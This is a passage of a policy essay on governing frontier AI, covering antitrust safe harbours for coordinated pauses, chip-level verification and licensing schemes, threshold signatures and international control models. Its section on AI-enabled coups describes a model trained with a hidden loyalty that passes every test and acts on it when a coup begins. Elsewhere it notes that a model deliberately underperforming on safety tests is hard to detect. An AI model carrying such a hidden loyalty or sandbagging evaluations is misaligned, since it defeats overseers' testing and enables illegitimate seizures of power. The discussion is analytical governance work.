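**Guidance** is the quickest option. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, over Ferguson's dissent. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. That September Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He pointed to a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, under which companies could share technical details of attacks but not prices, costs or plans.

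Similar guidance would help with much of what AI companies want to do, but probably not with a pause. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they kept to models already on sale, and Felstead suspects that fear of regulators was one reason. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, asks the agencies in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* for generous safe harbours covering joint research, infrastructure, safety testing and data sharing. He is among the commenters most favourable to collaboration, yet even he excludes "naked agreements" on output.

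**Business review letters** each cover one proposal. The companies describe what they plan to do, and the Justice Department says whether it would challenge the plan. This suits a shared auditor whose contract the department can read in advance. A judge may find a letter or guidance persuasive, but neither binds a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, so a letter would not have prevented the Buist lawsuit.

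Antitrust experts seem to prefer these two routes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked a group of them in November, and its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that agencies may weigh safety against competition after *Professional Engineers*, and feared that they would soon be weighing whatever social aims were in fashion. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber gives no count, so they are only a sample of opinion. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced antitrust law under President Biden, also see no need for an exemption. Kanter says that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and that companies can make safe products without coordinating.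 He is right about jailbreak reports and shared tests, but his argument doesn't help a company that would stop if it could be sure its rivals would too.

**New legislation** could go further. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to plaintiffs' actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes amending the act to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, through a transparent process with a time limit and a review. The paper also proposes an exemption for AI like the one a 2015 law gives companies that share information about cyber threats.

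Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have tried a shorter route through the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. It apparently did not survive later negotiations. A must-pass bill is a convenient way to enact an exemption but a poor place to decide who may take part in the talks, because few members of Congress will vote against the defence budget over one clause.

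Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statutory duty to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold. The duty would bind companies that refuse to cooperate, and companies would not need to agree on anything. But someone must write and apply the threshold, which raises the problems in the earlier sections again. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to such a duty, but it lets the Commerce Secretary decide on each stop and does not require every developer with a similar model to pause.

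Where lawmakers can define the danger well enough, a legal duty with a published test seems better than a private agreement between companies. Until they can, a temporary safe harbour from competition law would let companies pause together under supervision.

### Terms for a narrow safe harbour

A safe harbour protects defined conduct from liability as long as certain conditions are met. Congress would have to create this one, because only a statute can limit private and state lawsuits. Its terms might be:

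1. **Subject.** Members may share test results on listed dangerous capabilities, discuss safeguards, and pause work on models that have those capabilities. They may not discuss prices, customers, pay, budgets or one another's products.
2. **Trigger.** The members publish the test in advance. Assessors whom they did not choose decide whether a model has met it, and tell the other members which capability is involved but not whose model has it.
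3. **Scope.** The pause covers internal use as well as training and release, except for work on safeguards.
4. **Observer.** A Justice Department lawyer attends every meeting. The lawyer can end a meeting but has no vote.
5. **Minutes.** Members publish minutes within 14 days. They may remove technical details that would help an attacker, but the antitrust agencies get the full text.
6. **Membership.** Any developer can join on the same terms, with fees in proportion to revenue. Members may not ask chip suppliers, cloud companies or investors to shun a developer that stays out.
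7. **Expiry.** A pause ends after 30 days. The assessors can extend it once, for another 30, on new evidence. The law itself lapses after two years unless Congress renews it.
8. **Liability.** While members keep to the terms, courts apply the rule of reason and award actual damages only. A member that breaks them faces triple damages, and possibly a per se case.

The second term limits what companies learn about each other's plans, although with only five members they may still be able to guess whose model failed. The sixth addresses China Daily's complaint, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that Amodei had proposed a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The published minutes matter more to small companies than the right to attend, because open membership doesn't help a start-up that has no staff to send to meetings.

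One remaining risk is that a pause keeps companies in their current order. If the leader is three months ahead when everyone stops for 60 days, it is still three months ahead afterwards, and it has kept selling the best model on the market in the meantime. A challenger about to overtake it loses those 60 days for good. The members could also choose a test that a rival's design is likely to fail, and outsiders might mistake this for caution.

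Executives who meet every month to talk about safety will get to know one another, and they could collude in private, where no observer is present. The government observer is also a risk, since an administration that has already used two laws against one developer could use its seat to hint at which developers should pause. If the observer or the assessors are careless, their approval would make an ordinary cartel look legitimate.

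An American safe harbour also has no force abroad. The European Commission could still fine the members under its own competition law, and a developer in another country could keep training throughout the pause.

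## Building chip controls that no single party commands

Members of a pacing agreement need to verify that the others have stopped, but they may not trust one another's inspectors. Chips could do some of the checking through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware (its low-level software) that report on or restrict how the owner uses the chip.

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers made an early case for such mechanisms in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that export controls have to be very broad to work on their own, which hurts American chip companies and encourages buyers to look for suppliers elsewhere. If a government could verify where chips were or what they were doing, it could block fewer sales. But some of these mechanisms would also let someone switch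 off chips that the owner has already paid for.

### Four things a chip could do

A chip can prove roughly where it is by replying quickly to a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times its reply, which includes proof of the chip's identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can delay a reply from anywhere.

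A chip could report how much work it has done by counting its operations and signing the total with a secret key stored inside it. An inspector could add up the totals to check that a training run stayed below, say, 10²⁶ operations. The hard part is knowing which chips were working on the same model.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests designing AI chips to limit how many an owner can connect in one cluster. The 10²⁶ training run described earlier took five months on 20,000 H100 chips and would take more than eight years on 1,000. The limit would work less well if developers found efficient ways to split a run among small clusters.

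A chip could be designed to run only while it has an unexpired licence, signed by whoever issues licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each new chip, with each block checking the licence separately. An earlier design by the same researchers used firmware, which would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat with a physical attack on a single weak point.

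### What Nvidia and Congress are doing

Only the first of these is in commercial use. In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips. The customer installs a small program that sends readings to Nvidia. Nvidia describes the program as read-only and has published its code. On Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the tool also checks a signed record of each chip's firmware and settings, a process called attestation. It uses attestation data and network delays to estimate which country a chip is in, according to a Reuters report relayed in Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

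On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

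The Chip Security Act would put a similar requirement into law. When its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, they said the necessary technology already existed. Nvidia's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". One sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, has since claimed that Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

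Congress softened the bill's verification requirement. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification" on each exported chip. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require any reliable way to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. Location signals would qualify, but so would site inspections or regular statements from a trusted company that none of its chips are missing. The Commerce Secretary would have a year to issue the rule, which would not apply to chips in the United States.

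The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released or passed the combined bill, so the final wording may differ from Huizenga's.

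Several details of Huizenga's text affect who gains power. The secretary could require different mechanisms from different regions and companies, so an American cloud company might only have to sign a statement while its Malaysian competitor had to admit inspectors. The secretary could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. The text also adopts the exemption from ordinary judicial review found in export-control law.

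The text also protects less against remote shutdown than it appears to. Under one clause, nothing in the section directs the secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, but the clause doesn't ban the secretary from requiring them. The text also lets the secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms after further study and leaves the department's other export powers intact. If Congress wants chips that only report, it should explicitly prohibit remote disabling.

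### Reporting and disabling

| Mechanism | Position in early December 2026 | Can it stop a chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of firmware and settings | Available on Nvidia's newest chips | No |
| Location estimates | In use; Nvidia is making them compulsory for foreign neoclouds | No |
| Location checks by delay, using independent servers | Demonstrated on H100s | No |
| Signed totals of training compute | Proposed | No |
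| Limits on cluster size | Proposed | It can stop chips from working together |
| Renewable licences and off-switches | Proposed | Yes |

If a report suggests that a chip is in the wrong country, somebody still has to decide what to do. Meanwhile, the chip keeps working, and the owner can show shipping papers or invite an inspector. With an off-switch, the owner can dispute the report only after the chip has been disabled.

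Reports still give some power to whoever receives them. Nvidia can see how heavily customers use their chips and refuse the next order from anyone whose readings look suspicious. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if doing so helped the company get approval to buy chips.

A manufacturer that can change a chip's firmware remotely can also turn a reporting mechanism into one that disables the chip. When Nvidia first described its location software, it was unclear whether the company could shut down a chip in a prohibited region, according to Tom's Hardware. China's main cybersecurity regulator had already summoned Nvidia to answer questions about its verification functions. A foreign buyer has good reason to want a way to check whether Nvidia can disable its chips without relying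 on the company's word.

### Why one signing key is too much power

A licensed chip checks a digital signature to confirm that it is authorised to run. The licensing authority signs messages with a private key, which is a secret number. Each chip contains the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. The chip cannot check whether the authority had a good reason for withholding a signature.

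If Nvidia held the licence key to its chips, it could switch off those of a customer designing a competing chip. A government with the key could do the same to a company that had criticised it, or to another country's data centres during a trade dispute. Unlike an export licence, which governs new shipments, the key would control every chip already installed. With it, the Commerce Department could have taken Fable 5 offline without sending Anthropic an order, by letting the licences on the company's chips expire.

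The authority that holds the licensing key may never need to refuse a licence to influence chip owners. If a licence lasts a week, the chip's owner could be refused every week and will hesitate to offend the authority. As with permits, an official can refuse by doing nothing, and can blame a technical fault.

Better security against tampering makes this problem worse. If a chip has thousands of security blocks, its owner will find it very hard to run without permission, even when withholding permission is an abuse.

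### Rules that the chip checks for itself

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose replacing case-by-case permission with agreed rules that each chip can apply by itself. They call the system flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could encrypt it, sign it and check it against the rules. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, a separate system would erase the secret keys and might also disable the chip permanently. That system would have no remote trigger, so nobody could use it as a hidden off-switch. The design would be open source so that rival countries could inspect it.

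Suppose the parties agree that no model may exceed 10²⁶ training operations until it passes a safety test. The guarantee processors would exchange signed totals as training proceeded. At the threshold, they would check for a valid test result and stop the run if there was none. No official would need to watch the run or see the model. The developer could also prove to others that it had stayed below the limit without revealing its exact total.

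Someone still has to write the rules, and Petrie and colleagues leave open who. Their options range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, meaning a minimum number that must agree. A quorum keeps any one government from changing the rules alone, but it could still target one developer, for example by banning a type of model that only that developer trains. The system could also enforce ordinary licences, which would bring back the power to refuse a particular user.

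Updates are another weak point. Guarantee processors might have to install new firmware every three months or so, and block the chip if they don't receive it. This fixes security flaws and keeps the rules current, but whoever signs the updates can stop a chip by withholding them. Several protections would help:

- The same update goes to every chip, in public, some weeks before it takes effect.
- A quorum has to sign each update, and the rules may not name an owner or a country.
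- A chip that misses an update falls back to a basic set of permitted work and does not shut down completely.

The last of these builds on the idea of "irrevocably allowed workloads", which Petrie and colleagues list among their possible baseline rules. If a hospital's image analysis were one of those workloads, no later quorum could stop it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers new chip designs, retrofitted hardware, and changes to firmware or software alone. Petrie and Aarne are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and to support simpler rules. A safety test is harder to automate than a count of operations, because it is very difficult to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming without exposing the developer's secrets. The rule in the example is therefore more ambitious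 than a plain limit on training compute, which would also leave less to anyone's judgement.

### One permission for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a much simpler proposal in *d/acc* (2025). To keep running, industrial AI chips would need fresh signatures every week from all three of a group of major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not refer to any particular chip, so they would work on every covered chip or on none.

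Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. The plan would exempt consumer hardware. He would rather rely on legal liability, and offers the plan in case liability proves too weak. He describes both as stopgaps, since work that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

The weekly permission is a short string of numbers. Once it is public, anyone can copy it to any covered chip, so a government can stop a rival's chips only by stopping its own. Buterin thinks this would also make it hard to give armed forces the exemption they usually get from national safety laws.

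Requiring all three bodies to sign, like requiring reviewers to be unanimous, guards against reckless approval but lets any one body stop everything by mistake or under pressure. If there were more bodies and not all of them had to sign, no single one could do this.

| Rule | Bodies needed to keep the chips running | Bodies needed to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1 | 1 |
| Three of three (Buterin) | 3 | 1 |
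| Four of five | 4 | 2 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |

### How three of five can sign

With a threshold signature, any three of five bodies can produce one valid signature together, while two cannot. Nick (2025), in *DahLIAS*, notes that in such a scheme all the signers sign the same message, so no body can slip in an exemption of its own. For weekly permissions it could work like this:

1. The five bodies jointly create a private key in five shares. Each body keeps one share, and nobody ever sees the whole key. Manufacturers put the matching public key in every covered chip.
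2. Each week the bodies propose a message, such as "All covered chips may run until midnight on 20 December".
3. Each body that agrees uses its share to produce a partial signature on that message.
4. Anyone can combine three partial signatures into one complete signature and publish it.
5. Each chip checks the signature and the date, then runs for another week. If only two bodies sign, there is nothing valid to publish, and the chips stop when the previous permission expires.

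The mathematics of a parabola explains why three shares are enough. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, but three points fix a single one. Suppose the secret key is 7, hidden in the formula f(x) = 7 + 2x + x². The five shares are its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The secret is the value at x = 0. The first three bodies could recover it as

3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7

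and any other three could do so with different multipliers. Two of them could not, because every possible secret would still fit their shares. Real schemes use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. They also combine partial signatures and never reassemble the key, so the bodies can use the same shares every week.

A threshold signature often doesn't show which bodies signed it, so they should publish their votes and reasons separately. Otherwise, nobody will know which of them to hold responsible.

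### What all-or-nothing permission leaves unsolved

Using one key for all covered chips prevents the key's holders from singling out one user, but it doesn't protect everyone from the holders as a group. A government that can pressure three of the five bodies holding the key, through their funding or staff, can stop every covered chip in the world. It can also make the bodies keep signing when they ought to stop. A government that relies less on covered chips than its rivals do would lose less from a shutdown, and could use the threat of one to bargain.

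Accidental shutdowns are also a serious problem. Suppose each body independently misses one weekly signature in a hundred because of a fault. Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, all covered chips would stop in about 3% of weeks, or once every eight months. Under a three-of-five rule, this would happen about once in 2,000 years, but it could happen far more often if the bodies share a fault, such as a bug in the signing software. A grace period of a few days would prevent many accidental shutdowns but would delay a real emergency stop by the same amount.

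All-or-nothing permission is also too blunt for most dangers. Officials worried about one model would have to shut down hospitals' and banks' AI systems too, so they would hardly ever use the power. FlexHEG could stop the dangerous training run alone, but officials could also use a rule that precise to single out a company. A global stop therefore makes sense only as a last resort against a danger that could come from almost any developer. For a single faulty model, an order that a court can review is a better tool.

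Under either design, a government can still cut off a data centre's electricity or refuse to sell it more chips. It could also try to build unlicensed chips for its own use, which is why Buterin expects random inspections.

### Privacy, security flaws and older chips

Even a simple report from a chip can reveal sensitive information. Fleet Intelligence collects data on how busy each chip is, which somebody might use to work out when a competitor is training a new model. Spies could use Huizenga's proposed record of every exported chip to find another country's largest data centres. A regulator can enforce most rules with much less information. For location rules, it would usually need to know only whether a chip is in a permitted country, and the owner could keep the exact address private until an inspector has grounds to ask for it.

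A security flaw in a licensing system could affect every covered chip at once. An attacker who stole enough key shares could authorise chips during an emergency, and one who disabled the signing system could stop them all. Buyers also have to trust everyone who handled the hardware. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* estimates that up to ten parties may have access to a secure chip between fabrication and delivery. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique adequately protects a chip's integrity during design and manufacture, and recommends several layers of checks. Open-source designs help, but buyers still need to know that the factory made the published design.

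Chips already sold would not have the new hardware. Firmware updates might add some functions, but with weaker security and only if the chips' owners cooperate. Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's older Hopper chips, including the H100, but cannot attest them. A large cluster of H100s could therefore still complete a 10²⁶-operation training run, regardless of what Nvidia builds into later chips.

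The more ambitious mechanisms would probably take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become widespread. Reporting can start much sooner, and a mistaken report does far less damage than a mistaken shutdown. It therefore makes sense to begin with reports that independent servers can check, and to settle who would hold the keys before any manufacturer builds an off-switch into its chips.

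## Sharing control among countries

Countries that split a signing key among themselves still have to agree who votes, who may build frontier models and what happens to a member that leaves. Governments first tried to settle such questions for a dangerous technology in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

### From the Baruch Plan to two classes of state

In March 1946 a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, advising a committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, finished a plan for the international control of atomic energy, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The board thought inspection alone would fail, because if every country could lawfully enrich uranium for power stations, inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with it. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium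 and thorium mines and own every plant that made material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as producing radioactive isotopes for hospitals. Any nationally owned enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge the government's intentions.

The Authority would also have spread its plants among several countries. If a government had seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would have alerted other governments, which would still have had plants on theirs.

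Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto because it expected American allies to outvote it. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. Stalin might have rejected any version, but this one would have required him to admit foreign inspectors and abandon his own bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons for an unspecified time. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

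The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed an inequality that the earlier plan was meant to end. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All other members promised not to acquire any and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament in good faith. A member can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

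Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, many fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason. But more than half a century after it took effect, the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers still have their weapons, and the other members have no way to enforce the five's promise to pursue disarmament.

The comparison with AI is closest for chips, which are scarce, physical and very hard to make, like enriched uranium. It is weaker in other respects:

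- A bomb always needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year.
- A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model, and its owner may not notice.
- Lilienthal's board could separate dangerous work from safe work. A training run that makes a model better at designing medicines may also make it better at designing poisons.
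- Governments built the bombs, but companies with shareholders and millions of customers own the frontier models.

### Four designs

| Design | Who builds frontier models | Who votes | What leaving would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One international laboratory | Member states, with no set formula | Losing access to the only lawful project |
| Intelsat for AGI | One joint venture | Governments, in proportion to their investment | Giving up a stake, and still facing a ban on rival projects |
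| Certification | Companies, under national law | Members set the standards; each state regulates its own companies | Losing chips and export markets |
| Training limit | Nobody | Member states, led by the United States and China | Losing chips, and possibly facing action against data centres |

**A single laboratory.** *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes a consortium that would be the only body allowed to research AI above a set capability level. Governments would immediately restrict all such work elsewhere. As in the 1946 plan, any frontier training outside the consortium would be a violation whatever its purpose. *Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute and claims that this would put dangerous AI under democratic oversight. That is doubtful, because some of the governments overseeing the consortium would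 be undemocratic and voters would have no second project to compare it with. Using a single secure site also gives up the best protection in the 1946 plan, because a host government that seized the site would have the world's only frontier laboratory.

**A shared venture.** In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar use a different precedent, Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global satellite communications system. They prefer it to the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

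When Intelsat began in 1964, the American company Comsat held 61% of the votes, Western European countries 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan 8.5% between them. Important decisions required at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. The United States could block any decision but could not make an important one alone. It ordinarily needed some European support because the other three countries didn't have enough votes.

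A permanent agreement replaced these terms in 1973. It tied each country's share to its use of the system and capped any one member's vote at 40%. A measure could pass either with two-thirds of the votes, if at least four board members backed it, or with the support of all but three board members, whatever their shares. Under the second rule, even the three largest members together could not block a measure that everyone else supported. The American share fell to roughly a quarter in the 1980s.

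The two researchers conclude that Intelsat brought major benefits to both the United States and its allies, compared with the United States acting alone. But the Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik. In 1984 the United States, Intelsat's leading member, also weakened the shared system to suit itself when President Reagan decided to let private American satellites compete with it.

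In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) adapts the model but calls the result a work in progress. A small group of democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and nobody outside the project could train frontier models. In the version on the site of his research group, Forethought, titled *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he thinks most of the benefit would come from having a monopoly on AGI development while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. These two aims conflict if a simple majority decides, because the United States would win every vote. A rule like Intelsat's 12.5-point margin would give the partners a say. China would also be in the position the Soviet Union feared in 1946, having to either obey a project it cannot vote in or race against it.

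*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving AI development to companies and regulation to governments. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's regulation met agreed minimum standards. Members could then refuse to import goods whose production relied on AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to export chips to it. The organization would never decide whether a particular company may release a model, so it would be much harder to misuse against one competitor. However, a government could still pass the review and then enforce its rules leniently on its own leading AI company. The scheme also excludes military AI.

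The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that opposes building superintelligence for now, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a registered facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

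A limit on compute alone would soon let dangerous models through. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a capability to a third each year, in four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would do what takes 8 × 10²⁵ now. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. To enforce this ban, governments would also have to monitor researchers and restrict what they publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. In its favour, the draft does not give anyone a monopoly on building frontier models. Its authors concede that the political will for it does not exist.

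### The risks of a central institution

All four designs, except perhaps certification, need a strong central institution. Certification could begin with a few countries recognising one another's rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares past institutions to identify the advantages and disadvantages of centralisation. Its best example of a central institution's strength is the World Trade Organization, because governments have kept trade measures out of environmental treaties for fear of clashing with the organization's rules. One institution is also easier to take part in than ten, which matters to small countries and campaign groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

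The main drawback is that negotiations take a long time. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 countries. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be especially slow because a few states have much larger stakes and more expertise than the rest. An AI treaty that took as long as the 1986 round could be out of date before countries signed it.

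It is also hard to get countries to join powerful institutions. Leading states stay away if the rules are strict, but rules loose enough for everyone to accept achieve little. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement chose weak legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States still withdrew later.

The evidence is mixed on whether a central body is easier to capture. Lobbyists can concentrate on a single institution, but when there are many, only the richest companies and countries can afford to attend them all. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than none, because it would block a better one. They suggest expiry dates and regular renegotiation. Those would help here too, though a government that wants to train a forbidden model could wait for a ban to lapse.

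### One project or several

A government could merge its frontier developers without a treaty, and Forethought's *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) weighs whether it should. A merger would end the race among Western companies, and a single project with government protection might keep its weights safer from spies. But China might respond by speeding up, and one project holding everything would be a more valuable target. Forethought finds the effects on racing and security unclear. It leans against a merger because it thinks power would clearly become more concentrated. Customers could no longer switch to another supplier, and no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose what the project was doing.

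*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the worst outcome, in which people use AI to seize power illegally. In the past, anyone attempting this needed thousands of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems that replace those people would remove this obstacle. The paper describes several ways it could happen. A head of state could order that military AI systems obey him personally rather than the law. A developer's staff could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later buys, so that it passes every test and acts on the loyalty only when the coup begins. Or a handful of people could keep the most capable model to themselves and use it to plan a takeover or build weapons before anyone else could respond.

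Recommended protections against a coup include training AI systems to refuse to help with one, having outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities, and having governments buy AI from more than one developer. A merged project would make the last two harder to provide.

Having several projects also creates several chances for one of them to go wrong. Suppose each has a 5% chance that insiders try to use it to seize power. With four independent projects, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If nobody could stop an attempt by a single project, having four is safer only if the other projects stop at least 73% of attempts. They are more likely to succeed if their models are about as good as the plotters'. But developers are under the most pressure to cut corners when their rivals are close behind. Regulating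 several developers to limit that pressure seems safer than merging them to remove it.

International partners could provide some of the missing check within a single project. They could encrypt the model's weights, divide the keys among countries, and place the computers in more than one country. A government that took over its local site would then have computers but no usable model. This protection fails if the project's staff can train a replacement from memory, or if the model is already running on that government's military networks.

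### What inspectors could establish

An agreement limited to large training runs is easier to check than one that also covers small ones. By the earlier arithmetic, performing 10²⁶ operations in a year takes about 7,900 H100 chips, which draw some 10 megawatts before cooling. Satellites and electricity records have a good chance of revealing a site that size. Reaching MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in the same time takes only about 80 chips, which would fit in a basement and use roughly as much electricity as 80 American homes.

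Inspectors could instead count chips, starting from the few factories that make them, but the count would have to be extremely accurate. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalent chips and inspectors could account for 99.9% of them, the missing 10,000 could complete a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations in a year. Chips sold before the agreement would be hardest to trace.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features in the chips themselves, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six, so no single method has to be perfect. The researchers think countries could eventually verify compliance without exposing their secrets, but nobody has yet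 built or stress-tested many of the necessary technologies. They also warn that the system would need safeguards against abuse. A foreign inspector who can see how a country uses its chips learns a good deal about its economy and armed forces.

Even perfect monitoring of computers could establish only that a declared data centre stayed below an operation limit, not that the resulting model was harmless, that nobody had copied the weights, or that no researcher had found a method that needs a tenth of the compute. METR needed about eleven weeks to judge how fast Anthropic was progressing, even with the company's cooperation. A Chinese inspector in California, or an American one in Hangzhou, would get much less cooperation.

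Inspection also cannot stop a government from seizing a site. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ run in about a month. The inspectors would detect the violation immediately, but the other members might need more than a month just to agree on a response.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries any such agreement would need most, have so far agreed to talk. Their officials met in Geneva in 2024 without lasting results. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed on a new intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to produce a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote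 AI governance*.

At their Washington summit in September, the two leaders formally set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and Beijing wrote "AI". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that neither side had explained which incidents would count. By mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

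The channel also depends on each government learning of incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger for using it could be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their AI companies report such events. California's 15-day deadline for such reports would be far too long in a crisis between nuclear powers.

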